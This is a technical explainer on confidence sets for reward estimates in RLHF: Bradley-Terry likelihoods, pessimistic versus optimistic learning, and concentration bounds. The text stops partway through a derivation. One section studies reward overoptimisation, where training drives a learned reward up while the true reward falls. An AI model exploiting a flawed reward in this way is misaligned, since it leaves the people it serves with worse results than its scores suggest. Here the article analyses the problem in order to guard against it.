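# Confidence sets in reinforcement learning from human feedback: pessimism, exploration and the limits of reward estimates

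## What goes wrong when a policy is trained on a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards behaviour that people can recognise as good but cannot easily write down as a rule. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA 2 were all trained with some version of RLHF.

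The learned reward is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. It can be quite accurate for responses like the ones the annotators saw but badly wrong for others, and training tends to move the language model toward responses the annotators didn't see. Since 2023 theorists have borrowed tools from the study of bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) to bound that error. They mainly work with the confidence set, which contains all the reward functions that the comparisons have not ruled out and is usually an ellipsoid around the best estimate.

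### Prompts, responses and comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from a contextual bandit, a single-step decision problem. The model gives a response $a$ to a prompt $x$, the response has some reward, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. A policy $\pi$ is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, normally one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. It often supplies the responses that annotators compare.

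To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their true rewards $r^*$:

$$P(a^1 \text{ preferred to } a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1) - r^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so even the best possible response loses to the worst one more than a quarter of the time, and a single label is weak evidence of which response is better. Adding the same constant to every response's reward changes none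 of these probabilities, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

Both papers also assume that the reward is linear in known features, so that $r^*(x,a) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,a)\rangle$. The feature map $\phi$ turns a prompt and a response into a vector of $d$ numbers, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of weights. In a language model, $\phi$ is the output of the network with its last layer removed. Zhu and colleagues hold $\phi$ fixed to make the analysis tractable, but acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, could continue training it too. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the weight vector that makes the observed choices most likely, and it gives an estimated reward $\hat r$.

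Maximising reward alone would yield a policy that gives the single top-scoring response to each prompt, which is rarely what anyone wants. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to decline every question. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*(x,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big].$$

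The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ give to the responses of $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree. The regularisation parameter $\eta$ sets the exchange rate, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker pull back to the reference policy. (Xiong and colleagues use the letter $\eta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) For any reward $r$ the best policy under this objective has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

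$$\pi_r(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, r(x,a)\big).$$

The Gibbs policy reweights the reference policy's probability of each response by the exponential of that response's reward. Developers cannot compute this policy exactly for a language model, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible response, so they approximate it with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Xiong and colleagues assume that the exact Gibbs policy is available for any given reward, so any loss comes from the reward estimate.

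### Two kinds of reward error

Let $\pi^*$ be the Gibbs policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the one for the estimate. How much value does $\hat\pi$ lose? Xiong and colleagues add and subtract $\hat r$ under each policy (their Lemma 2.3), which splits the loss into reward errors and a remainder that involves only $\hat r$ and the KL penalties. Because $\hat\pi$ is exactly optimal for $\hat r$, the remainder collapses into a single KL term:

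$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big].$$

The last term can only reduce the loss. The other two are averages of the same reward error, with opposite signs and over different responses. One measures how much $\hat r$ underestimates the reward of the best policy's responses, and the other measures how much it overestimates the reward of the trained policy's responses. A constant shift in $\hat r$ cancels between them, so it does not matter that comparisons cannot determine that constant.

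Underrating the best responses is the more manageable problem. The policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, but it does not depend on the data, so its distribution of responses is fixed. If the comparisons cover those responses reasonably well, the average error on them is small.

No such argument works for the trained policy. Developers computed $\hat\pi$ from $\hat r$, and $\hat r$ from the comparisons, so the reward error and the responses used to average it depend on the same random data. $\hat\pi$ puts more probability on responses whose estimated rewards were pushed up by chance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, found this split in reinforcement learning more generally. They called the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty" and the error on the learned policy "spurious correlation", and showed that the second appears even in a multi-armed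 bandit, the simplest case, with a handful of actions and no context. No algorithm can remove intrinsic uncertainty, because the dataset lacks the necessary information, but a suitable algorithm can remove the spurious correlation.

More data does not necessarily fix this either. Zhu and colleagues constructed problems in which picking the response that scores highest under the plain reward estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size, while another method using the same comparisons has a loss that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

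### Why picking the maximum picks an error

Suppose three responses all have a true reward of zero, and each reward estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three averages about 0.85. With a hundred responses, the largest averages about 2.5, and all of this apparent gain is error. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), and economists call it the winner's curse.

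In that example the selection leads only to disappointment, because all three responses are equally good. It becomes harmful when the errors are uneven. Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, and the reference policy gives each with probability one fifth. Their true rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the estimates are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The estimate is slightly low for the first response, correct for the next three, and far too high for the fifth, perhaps because annotators hardly ever saw anything like it. A greedy policy picks the fifth and earns 0.3 when it could have earned 0.8. In the decomposition, this loss of 0.5 is 0.1 for underrating the best response plus 0.6 for overrating the chosen one, minus the 0.2 by which the chosen response's estimate exceeds the best response's.

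The Gibbs policy approaches that outcome gradually as $\eta$ grows:

| η | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

At first the true reward rises, because the estimate correctly ranks the first two responses above the third and fourth. After about $\eta = 3$, the harm from moving probability to the fifth response outweighs this benefit, and by $\eta = 10$ the trained policy has a lower true reward than the model it started from. The estimated reward rises throughout, so that column alone does not show the decline.

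An independent check, such as scoring the trained policy with a second model fitted to held-out data, may not catch the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which concerns data-driven policies in general, finds that neither accuracy, nor calibration, nor a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data is enough to rule out spurious gains, unless the models are well specified and entirely unregularised. Simple linear and logit models may be more prone to spurious gains than flexible ones. Even a reliable evaluation would only reveal the problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that correcting the evaluation does not produce a better policy.

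### Overoptimisation in language models

The table shows overoptimisation, in which further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that most later work refers to. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

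The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, it followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-$n$, which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and $d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, with coefficients that depended on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little, and one with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

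Gao and colleagues also worked out why noise of the simplest sort cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and the true reward is Gaussian too, then a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of any gain in the proxy is real on average. The trained policy falls short of its score, but its true reward keeps rising. A decline needs errors of another kind, and they attribute it mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Their illustration is length. If longer answers were always better among the compared responses, the proxy will go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is the fifth response in the table again, and it is why the confidence-set literature cares so much about which responses the data cover.

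The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

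How far one can safely optimise should depend on the number of comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $s$, of which a fraction $p$ suits any given prompt, and prove that after $M$ comparisons no policy within KL divergence $K$ of the base policy can gain more than

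$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second part of the bound uses the same reasoning as the example of picking the maximum, but here the amount of data limits how many responses one can choose among. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, so the best one can do is find the highest-reward response among those compared. The KL budget should then grow like $\log M$, and doubling the achievable gain takes roughly $M^4$ comparisons instead of $M$.

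In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, or about 0.95 to 0.96 with simulated annotator noise). For the smallest proxies, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. If the reward is instead linear in features that responses share, comparing two responses can also tell us about others, and how much there is to learn depends on the number of features $d$ rather than the number of responses.

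Neither set of gold-model experiments can show a gap between what annotators mark and what people want, because both treat the gold model as the truth.

### Where the comparisons come from

In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset of comparisons. In the online setting, people compare new responses during training, typically from the current policy, so if the policy starts to produce a response that the learned reward overrates, a new label can correct the error. Hybrid learning starts from an existing dataset and adds to it. Xiong and colleagues consider hybrid data realistic for large models. They cite LLaMA 2, for which Meta started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more in roughly weekly batches.

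Gao and colleagues estimated that covering the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, and retraining the reward model on fresh data before each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The gain comes entirely from the $b$ term, which they associate with unfamiliar responses, so ordinary noise, which lowers $a$, remains.

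Learning from a fixed dataset and learning with new feedback call for opposite uses of a confidence set. Pessimism, the usual choice for offline data, judges each policy by its lowest value under any reward in the set, so a high score on unfamiliar responses counts for little. Optimism, the classical choice when one can still ask people for feedback, picks what to try by the highest value under any reward in the set, so people end up judging the responses whose reward estimates are least certain. In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, the pessimistic penalty is the optimistic bonus with its sign flipped.

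## How is a confidence set for the reward parameters built from comparisons?

Pessimism and optimism both start from a confidence set. Zhu and colleagues build one for a fixed dataset, in which all the pairs of responses were chosen before anyone saw the labels. Their argument compares the noise in the labels with the curvature of the likelihood.

### The likelihood at the true parameter

For the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons, let $u_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta^*,u_i\rangle)$, so a candidate parameter $\theta$ has the negative log-likelihood

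$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\langle\theta,u_i\rangle) + (1-y_i)\log \sigma(-\langle\theta,u_i\rangle)\Big].$$

The estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises $\mathcal L$ over all vectors of length at most $S$. Without a limit on length, there may be no minimum, because if one response wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward grows.

The derivation needs the first two derivatives of this loss:

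$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta) = -\sum_i \big(y_i - \sigma(\langle\theta,u_i\rangle)\big)\,u_i, \qquad \nabla^2\mathcal L(\theta) = \sum_i \sigma'(\langle\theta,u_i\rangle)\,u_i u_i^\top.$$

At the true parameter, the bracket in the gradient is a label minus its own mean, so the gradient there is a sum of independent noise terms with mean zero. The true parameter would minimize the loss if the data were unlimited, but with limited data this noise shifts the minimizer away from it. The same noise shifts the minimizer less when the loss curves more sharply.

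### Noise against curvature

The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma'(z) = 1/(2+e^z+e^{-z})$. It is 1/4 at $z=0$ and falls off on both sides. If no two rewards differ by more than $M$, the slope is never below the curvature constant

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{M}+e^{-M}},$$

and the second derivative is at least $\gamma\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$. Write $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$ for the error. A second-order expansion around $\theta^*$ then gives

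$$\mathcal L(\hat\theta) - \mathcal L(\theta^*) - \langle\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^*),\Delta\rangle \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i\langle u_i,\Delta\rangle^2.$$

Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, $\mathcal L(\hat\theta)-\mathcal L(\theta^*)$ is zero or negative, and dropping it leaves the noise term alone on the left. Now define the data matrix and the norm that goes with it:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_V = \sqrt{v^\top V v}.$$

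The small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity makes $V$ invertible. Both $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ have length at most $S$, so adding $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ to the sum costs at most $4\lambda S^2$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the noise term, then yields

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_V^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^*)\|_{V^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_V + 2\gamma\lambda S^2.$$

It remains to bound the size of the noise. Its squared norm under $V^{-1}$ is a quadratic form in the $n$ label errors, and the matrix of that form has eigenvalues of at most 1 that add up to at most $d$. Measured this way, the noise has a size of order $d$ however many comparisons there are. A standard concentration inequality puts it below a constant times $d+\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Solving the quadratic inequality for $\|\Delta\|_V$ gives Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues:

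$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V \le \beta, \qquad \beta = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda S^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant that they do not specify. The confidence set consists of all $\theta$ within distance $\beta$ of $\hat\theta$ in this norm. It is an ellipsoid, short in directions that many comparisons cover and long in the others.

Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with the average of the outer products instead of the sum, so their bound has an extra $1/n$. Multiplying both sides by $\sqrt n$ gives the form used here, with a $\lambda$ that is $n$ times theirs. In the summed form, $V$ grows as comparisons arrive while the radius does not shrink, and the ellipsoid contracts in the directions that the new comparisons cover.

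The noise step assumes the pairs are fixed in advance. If earlier labels influence which pairs people see later, the bound needs a different proof and a slightly larger radius.

### From parameters to reward differences

Nobody needs the parameter for its own sake. Take any two responses and let $u$ be their feature difference. Cauchy-Schwarz again gives

$$\big|\langle\hat\theta,u\rangle - \langle\theta^*,u\rangle\big| \;\le\; \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V\,\|u\|_{V^{-1}} \;\le\; \beta\,\|u\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

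The factor $\|u\|_{V^{-1}}$ is the width of that difference. It depends only on which pairs people compared, not on how they voted, so one can compute it before collecting any labels. The ellipsoid contains parameters that reach both ends of the interval, so no tighter interval follows from the ellipsoid alone. With probability $1-\delta$, the bound holds for every pair of responses at once, including pairs that nobody compared.

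Comparisons may not determine the reward of a single response. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so comparing them any number of times gives no information about the first coordinate of the reward parameter vector. The width of the vector $(1,1)$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, while the width of the difference shrinks with every comparison. They therefore subtract a reference vector from all features before computing widths.

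The same thing happens when every response has its own parameter. The sum of outer products is then the Laplacian matrix of a graph that joins two responses whenever someone compared them. This matrix sends the vector of all ones to zero, so the data cannot determine a constant shift in the rewards, and Zhu and colleagues fix the shift by requiring the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero. If the graph is disconnected, more comparisons within its pieces cannot show how the pieces rank against each other, and the width of the confidence set for reward differences between pieces never drops below a value that depends on $\lambda$.

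### An example with three responses

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with features $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The reward of A is then zero, so no further constraint on $\theta$ is necessary. The two entries of $\theta$ are the rewards of B and C minus the reward of A. Annotators compared A with B 400 times and A with C four times. With $\lambda=1$, the data matrix is diagonal with entries 401 and 5. The width is $1/\sqrt{401}\approx 0.05$ for B against A and $1/\sqrt5\approx 0.447$ for C against A.

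Let the estimated leads be 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C, and take $\beta=1$ to keep the numbers readable.

| Response | Estimated reward | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

A greedy learner picks C, which has the highest estimate. A pessimistic learner picks B, which has the highest lower bound of the three. An optimistic learner asks people about C, because its value could be as high as 1.15. Nobody compared B with C directly, but the width for that pair is 0.45, so C leads B by 0.2 plus or minus 0.45, and either could be better. If annotators compared A with C another twelve times and C's estimate stayed at 0.7, the pessimistic learner would switch to C.

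The pessimistic choice also depends on the reference vector. When rewards are measured against C instead of A, the reward of C is exactly zero, the lowest values for B and A are −0.65 and −1.15, and the pessimistic learner picks C. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the feature vector that appears most often in the data as the reference. Here that is A, which took part in all 404 comparisons.

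A radius of 1 is far smaller than the theorem allows. With $d=2$, $\delta=0.05$, $M=1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 11. The lowest lead in the set is then −0.07 for B and about −4.4 for C, so the pessimistic learner keeps A. B's estimated lead of 0.5 corresponds to winning 249 of its 400 comparisons, almost five standard errors from an even split, which most people would regard as settled. The ellipsoid allows leads for C from about −4.4 to 5.8, so it adds nothing to the derivation's initial assumption that no lead exceeds 1.

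### What the logistic curve costs

Most of that radius comes from $\gamma$. Without the factor $1/\gamma$, the radius in the example would be a little over 2. And $\gamma$ falls exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows:

| M | Chance that the best response beats the worst | γ | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

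The width of the confidence set shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed to reach a given width grows as $1/\gamma^2$. Raising $M$ from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 875.

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues has a misprint in its formula for $\gamma$ that understates the radius. They write $L$ for the length of the longest feature vector and $B$ for the bound on the length of $\theta$ (here $S$). The lemma has $LB$ in place of $M$, but it should have $2LB$, because each reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, so two rewards can differ by $2LB$. The lemma's own proof uses $2LB$, as does their Theorem 4.2, which covers the same estimator as a special case. With $LB=5$, the printed formula would make the radius about 146 times too small.

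If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Xiong and colleagues assume, $M$ is 1 and the exponential factor is modest. But *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that $M$ can be large for language models, because one response often beats another almost every time, which implies a very large reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model. Existing guarantees then become vacuous. Earlier authors had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable, and the paper disputes this with an algorithm that chooses its comparisons differently.

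### Less pessimistic treatment of the labels

The same constant appeared earlier in work on logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and gets a yes-or-no answer. In that work, $1/\gamma$ is usually written $\kappa$. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, give the example of online advertising, where a click rate of one in a thousand makes $\kappa$ about a thousand.

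They traced the cost to two worst cases that cannot occur together. The derivation above assumes that the labels are as noisy as possible and the loss as flat as possible. But the variance of a label is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is exactly the slope $\sigma'(z)$. Where the curve is flat, the outcome is nearly certain and there is hardly any noise. Faury and colleagues proved a concentration inequality that weights each comparison by its own variance, using the matrix

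$$H(\theta) = \lambda I + \sum_i \sigma'(\langle\theta,u_i\rangle)\,u_iu_i^\top$$

in place of $V$. Distances measured with $H(\theta)$ need no factor of $1/\gamma$, only one that grows in proportion to $S$. Converting them back to $V$ costs $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which at $M=5$ is 12 instead of 150. With more careful choices of what to try, they confined $\kappa$ to a term of the total loss that grows only like the squared logarithm of the number of rounds.

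Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, used the same idea for fixed datasets and for one chosen difference $u$ at a time. If the data contain $m$ distinct feature differences, the error is at most

$$3.5\,\|u\|_{H(\theta^*)^{-1}}\sqrt{\log\frac{2(2+m)}{\delta}},$$

where $H$ leaves out the $\lambda$ term. This has neither $1/\gamma$ nor the factor $\sqrt d$ that a bound for all directions at once requires. The catch is a minimum amount of data in every compared direction. If the estimates in the three-response example are correct, A and C would need about 37 comparisons before the bound applied, and they have four.

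Jun and colleagues also showed that, for some problems, any method that reliably finds the best option needs a number of samples that includes a term proportional to the constant $\kappa$. That number can grow exponentially with $d$ even when the best option is much better than the others.

### Sets that follow the likelihood

The matrix $H(\theta)$ changes with $\theta$, so the set of Faury and colleagues is not an ellipsoid, and optimising over it can be a non-convex problem. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) started from their set and relaxed it to a convex one defined by the loss. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) constructed a set of that kind directly. It contains every parameter whose loss is close enough to the minimum:

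$$\{\theta : \mathcal L(\theta) - \mathcal L(\hat\theta) \le r\}.$$

This is a likelihood-ratio set, and its validity does not depend on curvature. For any parameter $\theta$ fixed before seeing the labels, the probability of the labels under $\theta$ divided by their probability under $\theta^*$ has expectation 1 when $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the log-likelihood of $\theta$ rarely exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by more than $\log(1/\delta)$. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is chosen after seeing the labels, so $r$ must also account for the search over parameters.

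Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, computed this allowance by averaging the ratio over the whole parameter region. A copy of the region, shrunk by a factor $\rho$ and placed around $\hat\theta$, has a fraction $\rho^d$ of the volume, which costs $d\log(1/\rho)$. A smaller copy costs more in this respect, but the loss varies less within it. Balancing the two gives, for yes-or-no labels and feature differences of length at most 1,

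$$r = \log\frac1\delta + d\,\log\max\Big\{e,\ \frac{e\,S(2+S)\,n}{d}\Big\}.$$

The radius depends on the parameter bound $S$ only through a logarithm, whereas the previous best radius had a term $S\log(1/\delta)$. All constants are explicit, and the set remains valid when earlier labels influence later comparisons.

For fixed datasets, Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* that $r = d\log(en/d)+\log(1/\delta)$, which no longer depends on $S$, works for every choice of comparisons and every true parameter, however large. For $d\ge3$, some sets of comparisons require the factor $\log(en/d)$, but if the features are Gaussian, a constant multiple of $d+\log(1/\delta)$ is enough.

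In the three-response example, suppose B keeps winning 62% of its comparisons with A. The table gives the approximate number of those comparisons that a pessimistic learner needs before it prefers B to A, with $\delta=0.05$, $S=M$ and the unspecified constant in the ellipsoid again set to 1.

| M | Ellipsoid with γ | Likelihood-ratio set that uses S | Likelihood-ratio set for any θ |
|---|---|---|---|
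| 1 | 520 | 620 | 530 |
| 5 | 450,000 | 800 | 530 |
| 10 | 9.7 billion | 880 | 530 |

The simple ellipsoid works as well as any other confidence set when rewards have a narrow range, but it is useless here if they might have a wide range, even though the true difference between A and B is small. This is because the ellipsoid uses the slope at the flattest part of the logistic curve for every comparison, including those where the two responses have nearly equal rewards.

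None of this helps with C. If its true lead is 0.7, C has about a 20% chance of winning all four comparisons. The likelihood then has no maximum, and Chardon and colleagues' set contains every lead above roughly −3.9, with no upper limit. They note that in such cases the set is closer to a cone than to an ellipsoid. The lopsided comparisons that make $\gamma$ small still give little information about the size of the difference, but they no longer widen the interval for other pairs.

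Ellipsoids are still used because they are convenient. The highest or lowest reward difference over an ellipsoid is the estimate plus or minus the radius times the width, while a likelihood-ratio set requires a separate optimisation for each candidate. Lee and colleagues also give an ellipsoidal version of their set, but its squared radius is larger by a factor of at least $2(1+S)$. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) similarly attributes larger factors in its bound to its use of simple ellipsoids.

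### Rankings and trained features

Annotators often rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, in which the annotator chooses a response as best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators for rankings of $K$ responses. One maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, used to train InstructGPT, splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as ordinary comparisons. The split estimator has the same error bound as before, with $V$ averaged over all the pairs. In the summed form, $V$ includes every pair, but the squared noise part of the radius is multiplied by the number of pairs, so a ranking of four responses counts as one comparison,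 not six. This is cautious but reasonable, because the pairs are not independent evidence. If A beats B and B beats C in a ranking, A must also beat C.

The bound for the full likelihood looks worse because it multiplies $d+\log(1/\delta)$ by a further $K^4$ and has a smaller curvature constant. Zhu and colleagues think the proof is loose, and they show that the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance when there is enough data. In simulations with three-dimensional random features and 10 to 500 rankings, its error was smaller for both $K=4$ and $K=9$, with a larger gap at $K=9$. The theory treats $K$ as a small constant, in keeping with advice from decision research not to ask people to rank more than about seven options.

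All these sets assume a fixed feature map. If training also changes the features, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. For this case, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change and does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. They leave open how to get an error that vanishes with more data.

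## What changes when each comparison depends on the earlier ones?

The confidence sets of Zhu and colleagues are valid only if every pair of responses is chosen before any labels are seen. Online feedback breaks this condition because earlier labels influence which responses are compared next.

### Where the fixed-data proof fails

The proof treated the noise term as a sum of independent label errors, each multiplied by a fixed feature difference. If earlier errors influence later pairs, the feature differences are also random and correlated with the errors.

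Suppose responses A and C are equally good, and annotators compare them once. If C loses, the learner drops it. If C wins, the learner requests a second comparison. C's observed win rate is then 0% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4 and 100% with probability 1/4, so it averages 37.5% instead of the true 50%. Each label is a fair coin toss, so the bias comes entirely from the stopping rule.

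A learner can do more damage by continuing to ask about A and C until one of them leads by $k$ standard errors. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens for every $k$, even though the true lead is zero. So an interval of a fixed number of standard errors cannot stay valid throughout data collection.

In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári pointed out that proofs in three earlier papers had overlooked this dependence, and they proved a bound that allows for it.

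### The self-normalised bound

On round $t$ the learner picks a vector $u_t$ by any rule that uses only what happened before, and noise $\xi_t$ then arrives. In a comparison, $u_t$ is the feature difference and $\xi_t$ is the label minus its mean. The noise must have mean zero given the past, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. (Formally, the conditional mean of $e^{s\xi_t}$ is at most $e^{s^2R^2/2}$ for every $s$.) Preference labels satisfy this with $R=1/2$, because they are always 0 or 1. Write

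$$Z_t=\sum_{s\le t}\xi_s u_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}u_su_s^\top, \qquad V_0=\lambda I.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $t$ at once,

$$\|Z_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}} \;\le\; R^2\left(\log\frac{\det V_t}{\det V_0}+2\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

The name "self-normalised" refers to the matrix $V_t$, which sets the scale for the noise and is built from the vectors the learner picked.

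For the proof, take $R=1$ and fix any vector $v$. Consider the quantity

$$Q_t(v)=\exp\Big(\langle v,Z_t\rangle-\tfrac12\sum_{s\le t}\langle v,u_s\rangle^2\Big).$$

We can think of $Q_t(v)$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the direction of the noise. Each round multiplies the wealth by a factor whose conditional mean is at most 1, because $u_t$ is fixed before the noise arrives. The expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1. The proof uses no other fact about how the learner picks $u_t$, so it holds even when each comparison depends on the earlier ones.

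The most profitable $v$ would be one that lines up with the noise, and no gambler knows it in advance. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead average the wealth over random $v$, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance $V_0^{-1}$. The average also has a mean of at most 1, and the integral works out exactly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\det V_0}{\det V_t}}\;\exp\Big(\tfrac12\|Z_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\Big).$$

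Markov's inequality puts the wealth below $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and taking logarithms gives the bound for a single round. (Lee and colleagues use the same idea when they average likelihood ratios over the parameter region.) To cover all rounds together, we consider the first round on which the bound fails. The expected wealth is still at most 1 when the round is chosen this way, so the probability that the bound ever fails is at most $\delta$. Other proofs add up a separate failure probability for each round, which adds an extra logarithm to the bound.

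### The price of adaptive questions

The derivation of the ellipsoid for comparisons needs only one change. Putting the new noise bound in place of the old one gives

$$\beta=\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det V_0}+2\log\frac1\delta}+2\sqrt\lambda\,S,$$

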